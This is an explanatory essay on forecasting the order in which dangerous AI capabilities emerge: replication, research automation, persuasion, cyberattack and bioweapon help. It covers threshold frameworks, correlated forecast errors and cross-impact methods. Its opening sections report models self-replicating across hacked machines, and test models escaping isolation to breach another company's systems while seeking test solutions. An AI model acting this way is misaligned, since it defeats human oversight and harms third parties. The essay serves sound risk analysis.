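# Forecasting the Order in Which Risk-Relevant AI Capabilities Appear

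## What is being forecast, and why does the order matter?

Forecasting the order of risk-relevant AI capabilities means predicting the order in which AI systems will gain abilities that could cause serious harm, and how much time will separate them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most AI forecasts predict when a single milestone will arrive. Order has received less attention, though companies and governments have to assume one whenever they decide which safeguards to build now and which can wait.

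### Five capabilities

**Autonomous replication** is an AI system's ability to set up and sustain working copies of itself without human help. *RepliBench*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides it into four abilities. The system must obtain its own weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), install itself on new machines, acquire the money or computing power to run there, and keep its access while evading human control. Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) describes an example in which a model broke into a computer and copied its weights there, and the copy then did the same to another machine, in a chain of three transfers.

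**AI research automation** is AI doing the work of AI researchers, from single tasks to the whole research process. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published data in June 2026 suggesting that the best AI models had already sped up coding, debugging and research.

**Persuasion** is the ability to change what people believe or do through conversation or text. To measure it, Google DeepMind (2026) first recorded participants' attitudes. It then randomly assigned each participant to explicit steering by an AI, non-explicit steering by an AI, or a comparison group without AI, and measured attitudes and behaviour again.

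**Cyberattack** capabilities range from finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems to running a whole operation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment. The models then compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while looking for the test's solutions, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

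Unlike the other four, **help with biological weapons** leaves a person to do the harmful work while the AI advises. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus that people with only the internet had. It also cites a 153-person trial in a real laboratory, where mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether participants completed the work.

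Had help with biological weapons "appeared" by then? On the evidence of the written protocols, yes. On the evidence of the laboratory, no.

### Capability thresholds

A forecaster can avoid that ambiguity only by setting a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability, with a test for it, at which the capability counts as having appeared. All five capabilities grow by degrees, so without thresholds two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about which came first. For example, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), Anthropic found in October 2026 that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Someone who accepts the simplified test will say that autonomous replication has appeared, while someone who requires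 it to work against ordinary defences will say that it hasn't yet.

Forecasters also have to specify which actor a threshold applies to. CSIS describes a gate, where a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and a ladder of money, expertise, equipment and access that the actor climbs to reach it. AI adds rungs that make the climb easier. A state laboratory starts near the top and a novice near the bottom, so the same model may bring the laboratory to the gate years before the novice.

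*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most explicit public attempt to draw such lines. It defines a tripwire capability as one that should trigger costly safeguards under an "if-then commitment": if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays the model if they are not. Karnofsky wanted each tripwire capability to be one that might emerge fairly soon and to be described concretely enough to guide a test. It also had to have a plausible route to harm, with potential damage of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, and call for safeguards hard enough to need preparation.

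His six tripwires appear below beside the thresholds in OpenAI's framework and in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Capability | Karnofsky | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | No tripwire | No threshold; a topic for research | No separate level |
| AI research automation | AI can do all the tasks of a top company's main research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeds up progress relative to 2022–2024 | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | Progress accelerates substantially beyond historical rates; or AI can replace any Google team working on AI capabilities, at comparable cost |
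| Persuasion | Dramatically more effect per dollar than professional persuasion | No threshold | Exploratory: systematic, substantial change of beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| Cyberattack | Lifts a mid-level state programme to the level of top intelligence services; or dramatically speeds up discovery of valuable vulnerabilities | High: automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems using unknown flaws, or devises and runs novel attacks | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
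| Help with biological weapons | Guides a non-expert as well as a human expert could; or lifts several state programmes to the level of a top team in 2023 | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create highly dangerous new ones, or completes the engineering itself | Enough help to actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm |

No company in the table sets a threshold for autonomous replication, so forecasters must write one before they can place it in an order. Persuasion is nearly as unsettled. OpenAI leaves it out of the framework summarised here but includes harmful manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), a separate document written to meet legal requirements. Where a company sets two levels, the order may also depend on the level. For example, cyberattack capability could reach High before biological capability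 does but reach Critical after it.

The thresholds are also hard to test. Karnofsky proposed the "limit eval", the hardest test that evaluators could in principle run. For biological weapons, an AI might guide an amateur through a harmless laboratory task as difficult as making a weapon. For persuasion, experts might try to use AI to beat the best known cost per changed vote. A model that fails an easier test of skills the limit eval requires probably lacks the capability. A model that passes the limit eval might still lack it, but evaluators would have no practical way left to find out, and Karnofsky thought developers should then act as though the model might have it.

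AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. The recorded date for a threshold is therefore often the date when a company stopped being confident that its model fell short, which may be some time before the model had the capability.

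### Dates, order and gaps

A forecaster can predict when capability thresholds will be met, the order in which they will be met, or the gaps between them. Exact dates would also give the order and the gaps, but a forecaster can get the dates badly wrong and the order right. Suppose someone predicts that a cyber threshold will be met in 2030 and a biological one in 2034, but they are met in 2026 and 2027. The order is correct, but the dates are off by four and seven years, and the gap, which a planner might have been counting on, is one year instead of four.

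Models can cross five capability thresholds in 120 different orders, ignoring ties, so a full ranking is hard to predict. Many decisions require only part of the ranking, such as which capability comes first or whether one comes before another. Ties occur because developers test models at particular moments. For example, Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, and one assessment could show that the model has crossed two thresholds even if the underlying abilities developed months apart.

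### Why the order matters

The main argument for studying sequence comes from *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, an essay that the research group Forethought released in December 2025 as *The first type of transformative AI?*. The essay is about large changes that AI brings to the world, whereas this section has so far dealt with abilities that a model shows in a test. The changes may come in a different order from the abilities, since a model may be able to write excellent propaganda long before anyone with an audience puts it to use. Forethought concedes that such changes build up gradually and often overlap, and treats them as thresholds for convenience.

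The order matters because early changes affect who holds power, how people think about AI and what tools they have. Later changes will therefore arrive in a different world from today's, and plans made for today's world may not fit it. Forethought illustrates this with three hypothetical paths.

On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid self-improvement, and the world suddenly faces systems far beyond human ability with institutions much like today's. The priorities would be to prepare for automating safety research and perhaps for a coordinated slowdown. Most other problems could wait until superintelligent systems can help with them.

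In the "turbocharged economy" path, broad economic change comes before an intelligence explosion. AI systems take on larger and larger tasks, research speeds up in every field, fortunes grow and many people lose their jobs. Plans that depend on strong political will are more realistic in this case, because AI is already a major public issue when the explosion begins. So are plans for governments falling behind private groups or losing control to them. It would also help to know in advance how to direct huge amounts of automated intellectual work to good ends.

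On the "epistemics first" path, AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. If that goes well, large-scale agreements that look hopeless today might become possible, so Forethought would lay the groundwork for them now and put less weight on plans that depend on present-day institutions. If it goes badly, assistants mislead people on a large scale, so safeguards against that become urgent. Lizka, who co-wrote the essay, restated it briefly in *The first type of transformative AI*. A reader of that restatement also warned that a government with authoritarian leanings might get the new tools first and use the insight they provide to make its power permanent. Lizka agreed that who gets access matters as well as what the tools do.

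Some preparations are worth making whatever order the capabilities appear in. Karnofsky lists protecting model weights from theft among the safeguards for all six of his tripwires, though for persuasion only if developers decide that the capability needs restricting. But order still affects how much protection is needed and how soon. Using a scale based on one from the research institute RAND, Google recommends security level 2+ for its biological, cyber and manipulation thresholds, level 3 once AI substantially accelerates AI research, and level 4 once it can automate a whole team, so if research automation comes first, the most expensive security has to be ready first.

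Some people would plan only for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans across most intellectual work, because they see everything before it as a distraction. Forethought replies that this amounts to a bet on the silent path. The bet could be right if progress to AGI is too fast for earlier systems to change much, or if people who prepare for that path have unusual influence because few others do. Forethought doubts both. Technologies seldom advance in large jumps, existing systems already seem close to being able to drive major changes, and adoption can be quick. About a billion people were using chatbots every week some three years after ChatGPT's launch. Forethought also often found the proposals for helping on the silent path weak, though it calls this a subjective judgement and does not think the bet is clearly wrong. Its argument establishes that knowing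 the order would be useful, but not that anyone can know it, and Forethought is more confident that the question is worth asking than in its own answers.

They add that people can change the order as well as predict it. Funders and developers can fund one technology before another, and speed up or slow down adoption. Safety rules can also change the order unintentionally. OpenAI commits to halting development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards, and in August 2026 it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. A model that is strong in cyberattack may also be the company's best at biology or AI research, so a long enough halt over its cyberattack capability would delay those capabilities too.

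### Ways of reasoning about order

When one event changes the chances of another, forecasters describe the link with a conditional probability: the probability of one event given that another has happened. Imagine 100 equally likely versions of the next two years. AI research automation meets its threshold in 50 of them, persuasion meets its own in 40, and both do so in 30. The plain probability of persuasion is 40%. Given research automation, it is 30 out of 50, or 60%. For any events A and B, the rule is

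P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

The rise from 40% to 60% could come from a common factor, such as a general level of ability that improves both capabilities, rather than from research automation causing persuasion. The figures also don't determine the order, so the forecaster needs to know which capability comes first in the 30 versions where both thresholds are reached. If research automation comes first in 20 of those, it comes first in 40 versions overall, because it arrives without persuasion in another 20. Persuasion comes first in 20, and neither threshold is reached in the remaining 40.

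Three methods try to supply this missing information about sequence.

A **cross-impact matrix** is a table of judgements about how each event, if it happened, would change the probability of every other. Analysts use it to check whether separate forecasts are consistent with one another and, in some versions, to simulate possible sequences of events.

A **dependency roadmap** shows which capabilities depend on which others, then assigns dates or stages to the steps. The AI Security Institute's division of replication into four abilities is a small map of such dependencies, since a system that lacks any one of them probably cannot replicate on its own.

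A **precedence argument** is an argument that one capability must, or probably will, come before another. For example, Karnofsky suggests that AI will automate AI research before most other research, because developers are likely to train for it directly, experiments give quick feedback, and little of the work requires a physical presence.

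## Can the order be forecast when the dates cannot?

A forecaster who is unsure of every date can still be fairly sure of the order, because much of what speeds up or slows down AI affects all of its capabilities together. A shortage of chips would delay every threshold, and a better training method would bring every threshold forward. Such shared errors make the predicted dates wrong without changing the order. The best evidence on how much of the error capabilities share comes from studies of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

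### Why shared errors protect the order

Suppose a forecaster gives capability A a median date of 2032 and capability B a median date of 2034. Suppose also that the error in each date follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of three years. Then A has about a two-in-three chance of arriving between 2029 and 2035, and B has the same chance of arriving between 2031 and 2037. Neither range would help a planner much, and the two overlap by four years.

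A comes first whenever B's date minus A's date is positive. That difference averages two years, and its standard deviation depends on r, the correlation between the two errors:

standard deviation of the difference = 3 × √(2 × (1 − r)) years.

If the errors are independent (r = 0), the standard deviation of the gap between the two dates is 4.2 years, so a two-year lead gives A only a 68% probability of coming first. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 1.9 years and the probability rises to 85%. At a correlation of 0.95, the probability is 98%, although each date is still as uncertain as before.

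The same formula gives the probability that the capability with the earlier median comes first for other distances between the medians:

| Distance between medians | r = 0 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 55% | 57% | 60% | 70% |
| Two years | 68% | 77% | 85% | 98% |
| Four years | 83% | 93% | 98% | over 99% |

When the medians are only six months apart, even a correlation of 0.95 gives just a 70% chance of the expected order, so capabilities that look about equally near can't be ranked reliably. The calculation also assumes that the medians are right on average. If a forecaster has misjudged which capability is harder, assuming correlated errors raises the probability they put on the wrong order from 68% to 98%.

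### One scale of difficulty

Errors would correlate strongly if every capability depended on a single general level of ability. Psychologists have long modelled exam results this way. In the Rasch model, the simplest version, each person has one ability, each question has one difficulty, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between them. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes how researchers apply the Rasch model to AI, treating language models as the people and benchmark items as the questions.

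If dangerous capabilities lay on a single scale of difficulty, AI would reach them in order of difficulty, however fast it progressed. Suppose the best model scores 30 points today and two dangerous capabilities have thresholds at 40 and 50. At five points a year, models reach the thresholds in two and four years. At two points a year, they take five and ten years, so slower progress widens the gap between the dates without changing the order.

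In this model, misjudging the speed of progress shifts both forecast dates in the same direction, while misjudging the difficulty of one threshold shifts only that threshold's date. A correlation of 0.8 between the errors in the two dates means, roughly, that shared causes such as speed account for 80% of the variance in each error.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale for the research institute Epoch AI, with co-authors at Google DeepMind. Their equation is

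score = S(slope × (ability − difficulty)),

where S is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation in results on average, and for those with more than 25 scores it explained 71%. The estimated abilities also closely followed task length, the time a human expert would need for the longest tasks a model completes at a given success rate.

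Their data contain a good example of a shared error. The best models gained about 0.35 units of ability a year until April 2024 and about 0.69 afterwards. Someone extrapolating the old pace would have expected models to reach 50% on a benchmark one unit away after 2.8 years, and on a benchmark two units away after 5.7 years. At the new pace the waits are 1.5 and 2.9 years. Both forecasts are too late by a factor of two, but they have the benchmarks in the right order. (The break itself is less certain than these figures suggest, because the method also found accelerations in 38% of simulated histories that had none.)

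The order can still depend on where the forecaster sets the thresholds. If benchmark X has difficulty 1 and slope 1, and benchmark Y has difficulty 1.5 and slope 4, models reach 50% on X first, since they need an ability of 1 for X and 1.5 for Y. But they reach 90% on Y first, since they need an ability of 2.0 for Y and 3.2 for X. X requires more ability at 90% because its gentle slope means that it mixes easy questions with very hard ones.

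In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models acquire abilities in a stable order during training. They gave the models 91 simple tasks, such as copying, translating and drawing a logical conclusion, and recorded when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed level. The timing differed between models, but the order was much the same. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, on a scale where 1 means identical orders, 0 means unrelated ones and −1 means reversed ones. The agreement dropped substantially when they defined the threshold as a fraction of each model's own best score. This is the most direct evidence that AI abilities can appear in a consistent order even when their timing varies, but tasks such as changing a word to capitals are far simpler than breaking into a network.

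### Do AI abilities lie on one scale?

Ho and colleagues assumed a single scale and found that it worked fairly well. Other researchers have tested the assumption with factor analysis and related methods, which use a few hidden quantities to explain the correlations among many tests. They usually find one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that this factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found that it explained 95%, but the audit covered only ten models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that it explained about half for a broader and patchier set of tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier analysis of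 29 models in which the largest of three factors accounted for only 33% of the shared variation. These percentages depend heavily on the method and the choice of tests, so I would not read much into the differences.

A large factor may also mostly reflect the passage of time. Among children aged three to fifteen, height and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age, although neither causes the other. Similarly, a model from 2026 beats one from 2022 at almost everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures.

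Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, removed the time trend from scores recorded in July 2026 for 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The main factor's share of the tests' common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was too small to estimate the fall precisely, and the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33 points.

The lower figure is more useful for forecasting order, because forecasters already expect later models to be better. They need to know whether a surprise in one ability comes with surprises in the others, and Zhu's result suggests that models that do better than expected for their date on one test tend to do so on the rest. The figure can't be used directly in the calculation with A and B, because it describes differences between models, not errors in forecasts. But if the errors did correlate at 0.6, a capability with a two-year lead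 would have a 77% chance of coming first, which is higher than 68% but well below 98%.

To check how much a single number leaves out, Zhu also hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. On four benchmarks that imitate paid work, a simple average of the other tests explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The advantage disappeared under some other statistical methods, so the extra structure is probably real but small.

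Some evidence suggests that the common factor is weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that it explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. However, the later group contained only four models. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still has a dominant factor, which makes a collapse unlikely.

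Whether the factor will last depends on why it exists. Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives performance on apparently unrelated tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. It also describes a "contingent" world, in which each ability needs separate work and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers pay to improve them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but Epoch AI sees a hint of the contingent one in a second, weaker factor it nicknames "Claudiness". This factor reflects that Anthropic's models were unusually good at long computer tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits what the company had chosen to work on.

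If the order in which dangerous capabilities appear is not fixed, it would depend largely on what developers decide to fund or suppress. Developers have strong commercial reasons to improve coding, which includes much of what is needed to automate AI research, but no commercial reason to make models more helpful with biological weapons, except as a by-product of making them better at biology. An order inferred from past scores could therefore change if a company's priorities changed.

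### What uneven ability does to the argument

Researchers call AI ability "jagged" when a model does very well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of competence beside "holes" of error, and cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) adds cases in which larger models do worse than smaller ones, which is inconsistent with a single scale of ability.

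Jaggedness matters most for thresholds that require several skills at once, as autonomous replication does. Weakness in one skill can delay the whole capability, however high the model's average ability. The forecast date for that capability then has an error that the forecasts for other capabilities do not share.

It also makes the order of difficulty hard to guess. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, reports that most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. So even if a fixed order exists, a forecaster can't find it by asking what people find hard.

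The Policy Lab replaced the single scale with four: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks that a model carries out on its own, and older question-answering tests. Four scales predicted held-out scores far better than one. But only 6% of the possible scores existed, and the analysts had to add assumptions about how people and successive models rank to get a unique set of scales.

Questions about knowledge relevant to biological and chemical weapons fell on the scientific scale, and long software tasks on the scale for acting alone. Cyberattack, AI research automation and autonomous replication all rely on long computer tasks, so their relative order should be easier to forecast than where help with biological weapons falls among them. Still, the scales largely rise together. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.875 between general capability and hazardous biosecurity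 knowledge (the paper prints it as negative because it scores the test in reverse), though knowledge is only part of helping someone make a weapon.

Persuasion fits the single scale worst. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models, usually with another AI playing the person to be persuaded. The eight reliable tests ranked the models very differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.25, which fell to zero among the five strongest models. Scores on tests of honest argument mostly rose with general capability, but scores on two of the three reliable manipulation tests did not.

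Much of the disagreement came from refusals to manipulate. When prompted to write paragraphs supporting a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim 64% of the time. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only paragraphs that did support the claim, its success rate was 91%, against a median of 63%. The ability to manipulate may therefore follow the common factor quite well even though its observed use does not. Forecasters have to specify whether a persuasion threshold refers to a model's ability or to its behaviour when prompted.

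Specialised systems also make forecasting harder. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can score low on its general index and still be very capable in its own field. The first system to meet a biological threshold might be such a model. If so, the general ability of the leading chatbots would be a poor guide to when the threshold is met.

### How to score a forecast of order

The simplest way to score a forecast of order is to count the pairs of capabilities it puts in the right order. Five capabilities make ten pairs. If the forecast is A, B, C, D, E and the actual order is B, A, C, E, D, the forecast is wrong about two pairs, A and B and D and E, and right about the other eight.

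Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall developed in 1938, turns this count into a number between −1 and 1:

tau = (pairs right − pairs wrong) / all pairs.

With eight pairs ordered correctly and two incorrectly, Kendall's tau is (8 − 2) / 10, or 0.6. A perfect forecast scores 1, a completely reversed one scores −1, and random guessing averages 0. If two thresholds are met at the same time, the pair counts as neither right nor wrong, and a variant called tau-b adjusts for this. The order of a pair is known once one of its thresholds is met, so scoring can begin before all five capabilities have appeared.

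A random order of five capabilities has about a 12% chance of scoring a tau of 0.6 or higher, which means getting at least eight of the ten pairs right. Of the 120 possible orders, one has all ten pairs right, four have nine right and nine have eight right, for a total of 14. The chance is higher than the roughly 5% chance of getting eight or more heads in ten independent coin tosses because the pairs are not independent. Anyone who puts A before B and B before C has also put A before C. To meet the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, a forecaster needs at least nine pairs right.

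Even a skilled forecaster might not meet that standard. Suppose five capabilities have correct median dates two years apart, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of three years. A forecaster who knows those medians will order eight of the ten pairs correctly on average, but random guessing will do at least that well 12% of the time. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the forecaster's average rises to 9.4. Five capabilities are too few to prove skill, and asking more forecasters doesn't help, because all their forecasts are scored against the same history.

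More thresholds would make it harder to score well by chance. With ten capabilities there are 45 pairs, and a random order reaches a tau of 0.6 less than 1% of the time. Forecasters could get to ten by adding lesser abilities that appear sooner, but they would have to choose them carefully. OpenAI's High level of cyber capability can't come after its Critical level, so a forecaster who includes both gets that pair right without any skill.

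## How does a cross-impact matrix work, and can it yield an order?

The arrival dates of different AI capabilities move together partly because of shared causes, such as a shortage of chips, and partly because the arrival of one capability can change the chances of the next. AI research automation would probably bring the other capabilities closer, while a serious AI cyberattack might lead to security rules that make autonomous replication harder. Cross-impact analysis is a method for estimating many such effects pair by pair and calculating their combined result.

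The standard method gives the probability that each event will happen by a chosen date. It does not give an order, because the matrix can look the same whichever of two events comes first. Forecasters can get an order by adding information about time, but that order depends mostly on what they added.

### From a card game to a computer program

The method began in 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer asked whether people could base forecasts on their perceptions of how future events might interact. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) recalls that they first turned the idea into a game called Future for the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company.

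Each card in the game described a possible event and gave its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to read its effects, such as a 10% increase in the probability of event 12 and a 15% decrease in that of event 53. Players could also "invest" in an event they wanted, but it was sometimes better to invest in a different event that would make the desired one more likely.

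In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, wrote a computer program that played the game many times and counted how often each event happened. It handled time better than many later versions. Schindler (1979), in *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid*, explains that Gordon and Hayward estimated how long each effect would take, as well as its direction and strength. They also noted which events were likely or necessary predecessors of others, and the program first determined whether the necessary ones happened. But Gordon and Hayward identified those events themselves, so this part of the order was an input to the program, not a result. The standard version Gordon described in 1994 leaves out both the delays and the predecessors.

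### The standard procedure

Analysts start with a list of events, usually 10 to 40. Events left off the list cannot affect the result. Experts then estimate the probability that each event will happen by a set date. They can judge each event in isolation or, as is now common, take the other events into account from the start.

Next, the experts fill in the matrix by answering the same question for every pair: if event 2 occurs, what is the new probability of event 1? Their answers have to fit the probabilities they have already given. In Gordon's example, one event has a probability of 0.50 and another has a probability of 0.60. Among 100 equally likely futures, the first event happens in 50 and the second in 60, so at least 10 futures must contain both, and at most 50 can. The probability of the first event given the second must therefore lie between 10/60 and 50/60, or 0.17 and 0.83. The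 general rule is

(P(1) − 1 + P(2)) / P(2) ≤ P(1 given 2) ≤ P(1) / P(2),

with 0 and 1 as the outer limits. An expert who answers 0 in Gordon's example has contradicted an earlier estimate and must change one of the two. Gordon considers what experts learn from such corrections one of the main benefits of the method.

The program then converts probabilities into odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose event 2 raises the probability of event 1 from 0.25 to 0.60. The odds rise from 0.33 to 1.5, so event 2 multiplies them by 4.5. Using odds lets the program combine several effects without pushing a probability above 1. If a third event doubles the odds of event 1, the two effects together multiply them by 9, and the probability becomes 0.75. The program also calculates a multiplier for the case in which event 2 does not happen.

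A single run goes as follows:

1. The program picks an event at random.
2. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the event happens if the number is below the event's current probability.
3. It adjusts the odds of the other events.
4. It picks another event and continues until it has decided on all of them.

After many runs, the share of runs in which an event happened becomes its final probability.

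The experts' workload grows quickly, because n events require n² − n conditional probabilities. The five capabilities would need 20, ten events need 90 and forty events need 1,560. Gordon warns that experts are likely to tire before they finish. He also notes that the method assumes people judge conditional probabilities more accurately than unconditional ones, at least in some applications, which nobody had proved.

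Analysts can also make one event certain and run the program again to see how the probabilities of the others change. Gordon illustrates this with five possible events in the chemical industry. In his matrix, declining returns on conventional research have a probability of 20%, which falls to 5% if computers take over much of chemical research. Yet when he makes the computer event certain, the program gives declining returns a probability of 13%.

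The random order of the decisions probably explains why the result is not 5%. In about half the runs, the program decides on research returns before it reaches the computer event, so it uses the initial 20%. The average of 20% and 5% is 12.5%. Gordon's other test results also lie about halfway between the initial and conditional probabilities. For an event that has certainly happened, the program therefore calculates only about half the effect that the experts estimated.

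Panula-Ontto makes the same criticism in general terms in *Probabilistic Logics in Foresight*. An analyst who adds a policy to a standard matrix cannot ensure that the program processes the policy before its intended results.

### A worked example with two capabilities

Suppose a group of experts makes three estimates about the end of 2028. (All the AI figures from here on are hypothetical.) Autonomous replication, R, has a 50% chance of meeting its threshold by then, and AI research automation, A, has a 40% chance. If A happens, the probability of R is 80%. These answers are within the limits, and they imply four possible results:

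- both happen: 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.32
- only R happens: 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18
- only A happens: 0.40 − 0.32 = 0.08
- neither happens: 1 − 0.32 − 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.42

If only one of the capabilities arrives, it counts as first. If both arrive, the matrix doesn't show which came first. The probability that R comes first could be anywhere from 18%, if R always follows A when both arrive, to 50%, if R always precedes A. The range for A is 8% to 40%. The table below shows two sets of 100 futures that both fit the experts' estimates.

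| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both happen, R first | 27 | 8 |
| Both happen, A first | 5 | 24 |
| Only R happens | 18 | 18 |
| Only A happens | 8 | 8 |
| Neither happens | 42 | 42 |

In version 1, replication comes first in 45 futures and research automation in 13. In version 2, replication comes first in 26 and research automation in 32. Both versions produce the same matrix, although a planner might prepare differently for each.

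The width of the range always equals the probability that both events happen, which is 32 percentage points in this case. The method is therefore least informative about capabilities that forecasters expect to arrive fairly soon. Suppose they give each of two capabilities a 95% chance of arriving by 2035. The probability that both arrive is then at least 90%, and even at 90%, the probability that a given one comes first could be anywhere from 5% to 95%.

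Asking the experts about the effect in the other direction would not help. If both A and R happen in 32 futures and R happens in 50, the probability of A given R has to be 64%. Schindler notes that half of a consistent matrix follows from the other half in this way, a point he takes from Jackson and Lawton's *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (1976). Jackson and Lawton also derived limits on the probability that several events all happen, and suggested that these limits could replace the random runs.

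The sequence of events within a random run is not evidence for any particular order either. R happens first in 34% of runs and A in 24%, but only because the program is equally likely to start with either event, which splits the 32% of runs in which both happen evenly between them. If it always decided on R first, the four results would keep their probabilities, but the count would become 50% to 8%. Filling in a matrix may well still start a useful discussion of sequence, and Alberta CoLab's *Cross-Impact Analysis*, a guide for practitioners, recommends the method for exploring how events may "be sequenced".

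The experts may have had an order in mind when they answered. Schindler quotes the researchers Mitchell and Tydeman, who found that the conditional question often confused people. Many took it to mean "If A happened *first*, what is the probability of B?" In the example, the right answer to that question is 5 out of 13 (38%) in version 1 and 24 out of 32 (75%) in version 2, but the standard calculation needs 80% in both. An expert who misreads the question this way therefore gives information about order, but the program treats it as an ordinary conditional probability.

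In 1978 Mitchell and Tydeman published a version in which experts judge order directly. For each pair of events, the experts estimate how likely each event is if the other has already happened, and if the other has already failed to happen. They also estimate which event would come first if both occurred. These estimates give a probability for each of eight ordered outcomes.

In the example above, the last question would be enough. If experts thought R had a 25% chance of coming first when both happen, R would come first in 8 of those 32 futures, as in version 2. This works only because the experts have forecast the order themselves.

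Answers about pairs also do not always produce a ranking. Let C stand for cyberattack, and suppose that the orders R-A-C, A-C-R and C-R-A are equally likely. Then R comes before A, A before C, and C before R, each with a probability of two-thirds. No single ranking can match the more likely order for all three pairs.

### Adding time to the events

A more complete repair is to give each event a yearly rate and let the program simulate when it happens. At a constant rate of 0.3 a year, an event has a 26% chance of happening within a year and takes 3.3 years on average. Suppose replication has a rate of 0.3 and research automation a rate of 0.2. The probability that replication comes first is its share of the combined rate:

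0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%.

If AI progress turned out to be half as fast, both rates would halve and the 60% would not change.

Suppose that replication, once it happens, doubles the rate of research automation from 0.2 to 0.4. When replication comes first, the average wait after it for research automation falls from 5 years to 2.5. The probability that replication comes first stays at 60%, because the rate changes only after the order is settled. With only two events, cross-impacts can change the gap between them but not which comes first.

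With three events, cross-impacts can also change the rest of the order. Suppose cyberattack has a rate of 0.5, and meeting the cyberattack threshold leads cloud companies to tighten their security, which cuts the rate of replication from 0.3 to 0.1. The six possible orders then have the following probabilities.

| Order | No cross-impact | Cyberattack slows replication |
|---|---|---|
| C, R, A | 30.0% | 16.7% |
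| C, A, R | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| R, C, A | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| R, A, C | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| A, C, R | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| A, R, C | 7.5% | 7.5% |

In both columns, cyberattack has a 50% probability of coming first, because the rates don't change until the first event occurs. But the most likely full order is now C, A, R instead of C, R, A. The chance that replication comes before research automation has dropped from 60% to 47%, so a forecaster who studied only those two capabilities would have picked the wrong one as more likely to come before the other.

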